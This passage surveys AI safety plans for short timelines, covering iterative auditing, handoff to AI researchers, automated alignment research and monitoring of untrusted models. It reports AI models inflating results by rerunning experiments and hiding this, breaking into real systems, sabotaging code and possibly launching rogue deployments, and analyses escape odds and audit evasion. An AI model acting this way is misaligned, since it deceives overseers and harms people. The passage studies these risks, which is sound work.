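Yudkowsky also thinks such schemes often do harm. Their supporters can dismiss any objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes draw people and money away from work on the more likely world. If a lucky break comes, it probably won't be the one a scheme required, and the people who kept working on the problem as it really was will be best placed to use it.

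Paul Christiano, who is much less pessimistic, made a similar point two months later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Even if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy in a different way from the one a planner guessed. Christiano therefore recommends that people who think the situation looks doomed try to raise the log odds of success, which is a more robust way to benefit from luck. Planners can still use nearcasts and other scenarios with stated assumptions, but it is dangerous to choose an assumption because a plan needs it and then forget how unlikely it was.

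Log odds also help people who disagree about the level of risk to agree on how much a piece of work reduces it. Christiano imagined a great success in alignment research that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first change is ten times as large as the second in percentage points, but in log odds the two are nearly the same, at 1.2 and 1.0 bits.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes a fixed threshold, *T*. Quality averages *m*, with random variation that follows a logistic distribution of width *s*. Then, in natural logarithms,

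log odds of success = (*m* − *T*) / *s*.

Raising the average quality by one unit adds 1/*s*, however far away the threshold is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about *T* can therefore agree on the gain, as long as they agree on *s*. This result depends on the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't hold when several things must go right at once. If a plan needs both a good alignment method and a company willing to use it, and there is only a 10% chance of finding such a company, no research on the method can raise the plan's chance of success above 10%.

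### Outs and luck

Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's measure but disliked the mood of "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) proposes a different phrase, taken from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to limit the losses, but this usually just means losing more slowly. A better player works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays so as to win if one turns up. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but that "dying with dignity" brings to mind a terminally ill patient accepting death, while "playing to your outs" leaves room for hope. The difference could matter in practice, since a leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of everyone's plans had hurt their motivation.

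Critics replied that Magic players can often identify their outs, but nobody can do this for AI. Somebody who plays to the few outs they know about may ruin others they never noticed. It's also much easier to invent a drastic plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that pushes even a few people towards drastic plans could do more harm than good.

Ladish took this concern seriously, but thought a shortage of people trying to make good plans was the bigger problem. Ladish admitted to knowing of no outs at the time, and said that people without any should start by looking for them. The essay usefully separates improbable things that people assume for comfort from things that have to go right in any successful plan. For example, a researcher can spend years learning to detect scheming because almost every good outcome seems to need it, without assuming that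 the rest of the plan will work out.

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) disputes that an AI takeover is nearly certain. It puts the chance of avoiding one above 10%, even with little extra effort and no surprising discoveries. Karnofsky starts from the view that a takeover is a fairly specific event, so people who think it nearly certain should carry the burden of proof. The essay then describes how things could go well with a lot of luck.

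The argument starts with the claim that AI at roughly human level may be easy to align. A model trained on human writing picks up humanlike concepts, probably including the idea of doing what a supervisor wants, and a little further training might be enough to make it act on that idea. Some fairly simple precautions could help, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, testing models intensively for bad behaviour, or training models using information about their internal states.

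If that works, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and do much of the remaining safety work. They might find a cheap alignment method that still works for stronger systems, demonstrate the danger well enough to persuade governments to act, or fix enough security holes to contain very capable AI. Any one of these could change the situation decisively, so safety research wouldn't have to keep up with AI progress for long. Karnofsky expects the whole effort to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, but thinks the same is true of most successful human ventures.

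The first step looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Karnofsky took some comfort then in how little reinforcement learning the best models had undergone. This method trains a model by rewarding results, and it can teach the model to deceive whoever judges them. Developers now use far more of it. Karnofsky guessed that they would and still thought success possible, but developers are no longer on the easiest path the essay describes.

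Karnofsky also considers three objections and gives each less than a 50% chance of being right. The objections are that AI might become far more capable than its supervisors too quickly, that human-level AI might tend to develop ambitious aims of its own, and that a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one of them were fatal, the chance that all three are wrong would be about 22%, which is low but still about twice Karnofsky's 10%.

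In effect, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky place humanity on different parts of the same curve. Karnofsky thinks that people who believe they are stuck at the bottom tend to value little except buying time for a miracle and supporting brilliant people who might produce one. On the steep part, many more kinds of work are worth doing, since better security, standards for AI companies and good relations with regulators could each make a noticeable difference.

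### Averaging over two worlds

Log odds can mislead somebody who isn't sure which of them is right and has to plan for both possibilities. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, an easier one where the chance of survival is 50% and a harder one where it is 1%. A funder can afford only one of two projects. Option X raises the chance to 60% in the easier world, and option Y raises it to 5% in the harder world.

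| | No project | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival in the kinder world** | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| **Survival in the harsher world** | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall survival** | 25.5% | 30.5% | 27.5% |
| **Log odds of overall survival** | −1.07 | −0.82 | −0.97 |
| **Average of the two worlds' log odds** | −2.30 | −2.09 | −1.47 |

Option X raises the overall probability of survival by 5 percentage points, and option Y raises it by 2. X also ranks first by log odds, which rise by about 0.25 for X and 0.10 for Y. The ranking is always the same for a single overall probability, because log odds go up whenever the probability does.

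The ranking reverses when the funder calculates the log odds in each world first and then averages them. X gains about 0.20 and Y about 0.83, because Y's increase from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five, while X's increase from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. This average doesn't reflect how few extra survivals Y's larger multiple produces. A funder who wants people to survive should choose X, since among 200 planets, half of each kind, X would save ten extra planets on average and Y would save four.

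Averaged log odds can also mislead when survival is already likely. They make raising a world's chance of survival from 99% to 99.9% count for slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. They can also make knowledge look harmful. Suppose the chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The overall chance is 0.55%, which has log odds of about −5.20. Finding out which figure is correct lowers the expected log odds to −5.75, although nobody is any less safe, so a planner who used this average as a goal would have a reason not to find out.

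Yudkowsky answers this kind of problem by using log odds as a guide for the short run and treating probability as what counts in the long run. A gambler who expects to make many more bets doesn't risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve the odds of survival can build up gains that multiply one another. Five doublings of the odds would raise a 1% chance of survival to about 24%, even though the first adds only about one percentage point.

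This is a reasonable way to value one step among many, but it becomes less so as timelines shorten. If only a year is left, there may not be time for the other four doublings, and a funder choosing between X and Y may be making one of the last choices that matter.

The right choice also depends on how likely the kinder world is. If the measure is overall survival, X is better whenever the kinder world's probability is above about 29%. If the measure is averaged log odds, Y is better until that probability passes 80%. The funder should therefore make an honest estimate of the probability and write it down before seeing which project the estimate supports, because it's easy to believe in whichever world makes a favourite project look best.

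## Aiming for partial alignment of the first AI researchers

Most planners who give up on proving every system safe in advance settle on the same smaller goal. They want the first AI systems that greatly speed up research to be safe enough to help align the next ones. This is a form of partial alignment, which means alignment good enough for a stated use and capability level, without claiming that it holds for stronger systems. Here the use is research, and the level is roughly that of a top human expert.

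Partial alignment is an attractive goal in a race because it could save time. Suppose the safety work needs 60 months in all, but the first 10 are enough to produce one trustworthy AI researcher. People then have to do only those 10 months of work themselves, and copies of the AI can do the other 50 much faster. This saves time only if developers can recognise a trustworthy system and that system can do the rest of the work.

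### Two minimum requirements

The two minimum goals Hobbhahn sets in *What's the short timeline plan?* are a version of this aim, and he expects catastrophe by default if either is not met. The first is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who has them run a copy. The company must have secured them to a standard called SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. The second is to prevent successful scheming by the first AI that speeds up research a great deal, perhaps tenfold.

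SL4 is the fourth of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A company at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies. The report describes such an operation as about 100 skilled people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, state infrastructure and legal protection. SL5 is for the operations those agencies treat as top priority, with budgets that could reach $1 billion. A state that understood what an automated AI researcher could do might well make stealing one a top priority, so SL4 is a minimum.

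Security matters so much because other safety work achieves little if a thief runs a stolen copy of the model without the owner's safeguards. The model might also copy itself out. Hobbhahn counts two less obvious failures: an intruder retraining the model on the company's own computers, and the theft of research secrets that let a rival catch up. Christiano now goes further and, according to Patel's interview introduction *Paul Christiano* (2026), wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets. A theft halfway through a period of very fast progress would leave them unable to slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong.

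The word "successful" in the second goal covers two cases. A company can train a system that isn't scheming, or it can monitor a schemer to keep it from carrying out its plans. Either way, the company would then keep the model from the public and use it for safety work. Hobbhahn imagines it doing 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company using the results to align and secure the next system. He has a low opinion of the plan as engineering, and compares it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone has thought about airbags or seatbelts.

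### Catching mistakes and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, describes a seven-step procedure for getting a system that isn't scheming. The title refers to bowling, where bumpers block the gutters so that a beginner's badly aimed ball still hits some pins. Bowman expects developers to aim badly too, because they won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work.

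1. Start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text.
2. Train it to be a helpful, harmless and honest agent with existing methods, such as human ratings, written principles and rewards for results.
3. Audit it at several points during this training, using many methods at once. Some examine the model's internal workings, while others prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
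4. If an audit finds a warning sign, such as a model that tampers with its rewards, look quickly for the approximate cause.
5. Rewind the training as far as necessary and try again, with a change that addresses the cause.
6. Repeat until the system appears, as far as anyone can tell, to be well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, change plans and explain as clearly as possible why alignment doesn't seem tractable.
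7. Release the system gradually, keep watching it, and go back to step 4 if serious warning signs appear.

Step 6 includes a condition for admitting failure, which few safety plans have, but the condition is loose. Bowman doesn't specify a number of attempts or who makes the decision, and a company whose attempts failed in a different way each time could keep trying indefinitely. A company that had promised its investors a release date would be very tempted to do so.

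Bowman is betting that the loop will end after fairly few attempts, and that any model that passes is very likely to be aligned. No single audit is reliable enough for this, but half a dozen good ones together might be. To pass them all, a misaligned model would have to keep its intentions from showing in its internal workings or its written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones. It would have to do this with roughly a human expert's ability, while people spot-checked its work. Bowman accepts that using this method largely means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

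The trouble is that repeating a test until something passes also selects for models that can beat the test. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model, and *c* the chance that the audits catch a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass, and each attempt is independent, then the chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned is

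(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)].

With some invented values, this gives the following results.

| Chance that one attempt works (*a*) | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average attempts until one passes, if audits catch 95%** | 1.9 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| **Chance that the passing model is misaligned, if audits catch 95%** | 4.8% | 16.7% | 48.7% |
| **The same chance, if audits catch 99%** | 1.0% | 3.8% | 16.0% |

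Audit quality is the same across each row, but the final model is at least ten times as likely to be misaligned when alignment is hard as when it is easy. A long run of failed audits is evidence that alignment is hard, so a developer whose tenth model passes should trust it much less than a developer whose first model passes, even though both models got the same clean report.

If developers remove the real cause of a failure between attempts, *a* goes up. If they only train away the symptom the audit found, *c* goes down, and the next clean report means less. Bowman thinks a company with an excellent and varied set of audits might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times without spoiling them, while one with only two or three audits could spoil them after a handful. In the essay's real example, a modest one, audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on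 coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed it.

Bowman wrote in 2025 that companies had deployed their best systems widely without discovering any deep departure from what they intended. Researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly would have missed. The record since then is more mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Bowman co-wrote, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

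How Anthropic found those cases is the most useful evidence on whether detection works. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and turned up three incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The break-ins were obvious once someone looked at the right transcripts, which supports Bowman. But Anthropic took seven months to look at them, and its conclusion that there were no other incidents as serious depends partly on Claude's willingness and ability to report on other Claude models.

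### Interpretability on a shorter schedule

Several of Bowman's audits need interpretability tools. Anthropic's interpretability team, which builds such tools, spent years mainly trying to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

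One reason is that the complete account has proved difficult. Another is that partial answers are now needed more urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke into somebody's system. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors built on these tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

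This is a clear example of a team rescoring its work. Under the old goal, the team counted an elegant account of one small circuit as progress and a tool that caught bad behaviour without explaining the mechanism as a sideline. The new goal almost reverses those values. The drawback is that a partial tool can show that a model is hiding something but can't rule out scheming, which would require showing that the model is hiding nothing. The team still does some basic science, so it could return to the older goal if the field had more time than the team expects.

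Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with experiments to measure progress. Two leading teams at rival companies made the same choice, which suggests that full understanding is a long way off. Even the new schedule may be too slow. Results that arrive 18 months after December 2026, in June 2028, will be too late if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

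### From preparation to handoff

Bowman's procedure ends with a system that people are willing to use. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the *AI 2040* scenario, continue from there in an accompanying alignment roadmap. They wrote it for Plan C, in which a responsible company has a short lead, and it ends at the handoff, when people let AI systems run AI development and safety work largely on their own.

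| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | It already has | Builds tests and safeguards while AI is too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research |
| **Mitigation** | AI speeds up AI research labour about threefold | Guards against scheming, and gets as much useful safety work from AI as it can |
| **Pause** | AI reaches the least capability needed for handoff | Stops raising general ability and spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy |
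| **After handoff** | The company hands over | Leaves strategy, the alignment of new systems and the handling of rivals to AI |

The least capability for handoff is the lowest level of general ability at which an AI could take over the work if it were also aligned. The AI must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. The threshold doesn't depend on whether the AI is actually aligned, so a scheming model can reach it as easily as an honest one. The pause is meant to ensure that the company hands the work over to an honest model.

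Greenblatt and Larsen would normally pause at this threshold because a month of delay allows more safety research there. A three-month pause yields nine months of work if AI triples the speed of research, and thirty months if AI makes it ten times as fast. The argument assumes that the company can keep its AI under control until then. If it might not, it should stop sooner, and a company with an unusually long lead can stop more than once. Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If China is advancing mostly by stealing American models, an American slowdown also slows China, so the leader loses almost none of its lead.

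The company also has to keep some of its lead for the AI to use afterwards. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a Redwood Research essay by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, explains that keeping new systems aligned as they become more capable takes effort that a careless rival can put into capabilities instead. If every month of capability work needs another month of safety work, the careful project moves at half speed. This safety tax continues after people have handed the work over to AI. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI that starts out in good condition has better than a 90% chance of coping with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, partly because it could find ways to gain more time.

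That estimate depends mostly on what counts as "good condition", which the essay calls being in a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems it builds are more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. The first AI doesn't have to be perfect, because each generation can correct some of the faults of the one before. The idea builds on an older one about corrigible AI, which accepts correction instead of resisting it. Supporters expect a nearly corrigible system to help people make it fully corrigible. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, which disputes the idea, quotes a supporter who says a series of such systems is like people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who are in much less danger than people on a balance beam.

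If there is a basin, developers also have to know where its edge is, which the ravine analogy leaves out. A toy model shows why this is hard. Suppose each generation of AI has a "fault score", and the next generation's score is the square of the present one divided by 10. An AI that starts at 8 has successors at 6.4, 4.1 and 1.7, and the faults soon disappear. One that starts at 12 has successors at 14.4, 20.7 and 43. The two starting systems are nearly the same, and a company whose tests were accurate to within 3 points couldn't reliably tell which one it had.

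Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but finds it unclear how it works and how easy it is to reach. Its essay also mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, which Redwood regards as a large part of the difficulty. The essay recommends handing over to AI only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and are easier to supervise. AI no cleverer than a top human expert might still work more than 30 times as fast as one. People could also hand over a few tasks at a time, for instance by keeping strategic decisions while AI takes over the research. Redwood would much rather have more time, and describes a rushed handoff as hugely risky.

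Greenblatt and Larsen warn in the roadmap that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. They still recommend it for a company with few resources and dangerous rivals, and they expect real companies to do something much less sensible. They think companies will probably race past the threshold without pausing, then refuse to officially hand over control even though people can no longer follow what is happening. AI would end up in control anyway, without anyone having checked whether it was ready. Greenblatt and Larsen agree on the steps, but Larsen thinks a takeover under Plan C is far more likely than Greenblatt does.

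### Whether AI can do the safety research

All these plans require AI that can do safety research well, and the evidence of this ability differs sharply depending on whether a computer can score the work.

AI is already very good at some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model supervises the training of a more capable one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. They judge a new method by how much it closes the gap between a strong model trained by the weak supervisor and one trained on correct answers. According to the blog Intelligibberish (2026), two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine Claude agents closed 97% in five days for about $18,000.

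Later work extended this to misbehaviour itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to invent training methods and data that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the problems significantly and largely preserved the models' general ability. Anthropic called the results "early positive signals" but noted that the benchmarks are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The second limit matters a great deal for handoff, which needs alignment to last through many rounds of training. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that agents can make real progress on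 a safety question once researchers have turned it into a score.

Somebody still has to turn the question into a score, and AI does much worse without one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this using two good papers that were not yet public. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate allowance of computing power. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's answers as they would a conference submission. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

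The agents did all the engineering without help but lacked judgment. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, tested others on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as important findings. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance, and usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with time left and more than half their credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. But with scores of 1 or 2, only a large bias would change the verdict.

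Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tried something in between, with an open-ended task but a numerical result. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

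The models' reports are more worrying than their scores. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better number, even though their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Both also made their techniques sound newer and more useful than they were. An AI alignment researcher that did the same could, without any deeper scheming, give a company a confident report on a method that doesn't work.

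The models seem to be limited by how well they carry out ideas, as well as by whether they have them. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the human technique during training, but rebuilt only part of it. This earned it the best score, though it did not mention where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the same technique and gave up after several discouraging experiments.

These results go out of date quickly. At the rate METR reports, the time horizon has more than doubled since July, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year ago would have. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the best models an average of 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which tested them on a broader set of Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. But the weakness in judgment also appears in METR's November results, in the evaluations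 that models failed to design well. A company that wants to hand over in 2027 needs this weakness to disappear within months, and no trend line yet shows how fast it is shrinking.

### Why a safe first system might not be enough

Kokotajlo is pessimistic mainly because some failures give no feedback. Trial and error works when errors are visible, but a scheming AI would hide them. Developers would go through Bowman's loop, see nothing wrong and stop.

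Defenders of the empirical approach reply that researchers can make misaligned models on purpose and check whether their audits catch them. Bowman wants teams who know every audit to try to build a model that passes them all. If they succeed, the audits need more work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because the teams can try just a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned. Greenblatt and Larsen's main hope of avoiding scheming also rests on experiments with such models. But a model trained to act like a schemer behaves as its makers imagine a schemer would, and a real one might behave differently. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore also want to study real schemers, which requires catching some first.

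Kokotajlo also thinks the plans allow far too little time. Several stages on the way to superintelligence may each require a halt, and some may require starting again with a different kind of model. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months, or even a year, would be enough, and thinks people working without AI would probably fail even with a decade. But Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed.

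Fast AI could fit a lot of thinking into a short pause. At 30 times human speed, three months is equivalent to seven and a half years. But research also involves waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a 60-month programme consists of 48 months of thinking and 12 months of waiting. AI that thinks 30 times as fast would cut the thinking to 1.6 months, but the programme would still take 13.6 months. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 12 months of waiting. More processors could shorten the wait if the experiments can run side by side, but not if each one depends on the result of the last. Hobbhahn's century of research in under a year would be possible only if waiting that nobody can shorten made up less than 1% of that century. A company that will pause for only three months should find out how much of its safety research is this kind of waiting before it relies on a speed-up.

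In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the first transformative AI probably won't be what kills people. He thinks the greater danger is that people will ask it how to align a superintelligence, get an answer that looks right but isn't, fail to notice the error, and build the superintelligence. This objection would hold even if the first systems weren't scheming and the company had plenty of time. It is close to Soares's objection to Plan A.

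The experiments at Epoch and Princeton closely fit Wentworth's description. The agents produced plausible papers with serious flaws, and only the inventors of the original work, or researchers who read through the models' logs, could see how serious the flaws were. There is no original work on aligning superintelligence to compare with. Redwood Research partly concedes this point, describing the work of making further handoffs go well as open-ended and too hard for people to check effectively.

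Its answer is to test AI on equally confusing questions that people have already answered. Researchers could withhold unpublished work, or remove an idea from a model's knowledge, and see whether the model rediscovers it. Kirgis and colleagues have in effect run a small version of this test, and the agents failed. Another answer is that AI only has to do as well as people would have done with more time. This standard is fair for comparing plans, but low if people would have got the answer wrong.

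Existing alignment methods have, however, held up better than some pessimists expected. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, Evans regards today's broadly helpful chatbots as a success for these methods, but thinks the methods are nowhere near reliable enough for much more capable systems. Evans's research shows that the remaining faults can be subtle. For example, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. An audit can find such a bias if somebody thinks to look for it, and Chen and colleagues have shown that agents can help remove a fault once somebody can measure it.

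Nobody in the debate claims to know how to align a superintelligence. Christiano thinks that fixing the flaws in how developers grade their models will help for the next few generations, but Patel reports that Christiano gives no current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a solution as progress speeds up. Bowman expects the bumpers to start failing at about the same stage, when AI becomes much better than people at reasoning about safety and might evade audits in ways no human tester would think of. Automated researchers are supposed to have found something better by then.

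So the partial goal works only if AI becomes good at hard-to-check safety research before it becomes too capable for the old audits. Today's models are developing in the opposite order, improving fastest at work that a computer can score. Before starting its pause, a company following the roadmap could at least test its best model on several unpublished alignment problems that its own staff have solved, and have those staff grade the answers. If the model still got 1 or 2 out of 6, the company would have no good reason to expect three months of the model's work to produce what people had failed to find in years.

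## Using untrusted models under monitoring, with few resources

A company that can't trust its model with alignment research can still have it write code, run experiments and look for security holes, while limiting what the model can access, monitoring what it does and checking its work. Such a model is called "untrusted", meaning that it is capable enough to do serious harm and nobody has established that its intentions are good.

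This goal is less scientifically demanding than partial alignment because it doesn't require finding out the model's goals. The company has to show that serious harm would remain unlikely even if the model were misaligned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now applies that standard to its own test environments. In October 2026, three months after models in one of its tests attacked real people online, AISI wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that these environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

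### How unlikely is unlikely enough

*Ten people on the inside*, by Shlegeris, describes four regimes. In the most cautious, the "safety case" regime, a developer wants the chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use to be below 1%, and below 5% if a model tries fairly hard to defeat the safety measures.

The two figures are linked. Let *q* be the chance that the model tries hard to escape, and *e* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If a model that doesn't try never escapes, then

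chance of escape = *q* × *e*.

With *e* at 5%, the total stays below 1% only if *q* is below 20%. A company that thinks its model has a 50% chance of trying would have to get *e* below 2%, and one that knows nothing about its model's goals should aim for less than 1%. So even the cautious regime relies partly on evidence that the model probably isn't scheming.

Shlegeris expects racing companies to miss these figures, because a developer in a great hurry is much less able to install safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution. The figures also apply to one company at a time. If five companies each ran an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one escape in the year would be 4.9%.

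### What the evidence looks like

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company might argue the point. It divides the case about misalignment into eight claims, four of which matter most here.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities that they can use covertly | Unlikely |
| The models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
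| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from a known misalignment, or from a hidden one limited to certain contexts | Likely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from a hidden, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

The last row is the closest to what monitored use needs, and Anthropic is least confident about it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of hidden, pervasive misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is then 0.8%. If the misalignment were certain, it would be 40%. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the evidence about the models' intentions.

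That evidence has four parts: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that each part alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them is reasonable if the parts would fail for different reasons. But a model that knows when it is being tested could undermine more than one part, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

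Evidence about safeguards is more practical. An outsider would want to know how much of the model's activity anyone reviews, how often the review catches bad behaviour that testers have planted, how quickly people act on an alert, and whether a safeguard is working at all. Anthropic reports tests of its monitoring and lists the monitoring's limitations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. The commentary also reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

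Some of the best evidence comes only after people start using the model. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic held a new 24-hour review before giving staff wide use of an earlier Mythos model, yet saw the most worrying behaviour only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation than on tests beforehand. That seems right, although it means accepting some of the risk in order to collect the evidence.

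Outside reviewers have had varying success in checking these arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, reviewers with only a document can find a gap in the reasoning but can't confirm that a monitor ran on a given day. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review and hadn't.

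METR had looked at the safeguards more directly earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that these agents could have launched a "rogue deployment" on a minimal scale, in which AI keeps working by itself and nobody is aware of it, and that they had a motive to do so. A minimal deployment is a long way from a catastrophe. But the cautious regime requires a company to show that escape is unlikely, and METR, an outsider with unusual access, couldn't rule out the first step towards it.

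### Why the claim expires

A claim about monitored use covers a particular model under particular safeguards. When a stronger model arrives, the same safeguards give less protection, because the model is better at finding holes in them and its work is harder for people to check. Companies also tend to give a more useful model more access.

Suppose a model that tries hard to escape has a 1% chance of succeeding today, and this chance doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does. It would pass Shlegeris's 5% limit after a little over eight months and reach 10% by the end of the year. Nobody knows whether the risk of escape grows nearly that fast. But a claim in January that the risk is below the limit may be false by October, even if no safeguard has broken.

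Outside reviewers are struggling to keep up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, and the time horizon doubles in about that time. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

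Anthropic warns that abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models get larger, so a claim could fail between two scheduled reviews. A company can guard against this by writing an expiry condition into the claim, such as a date or a test score that cancels it. It also has to decide what to do when the condition is met. If it plans only to keep using the stronger model with the old safeguards, monitoring has only postponed the problem.

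### What happened in July 2026

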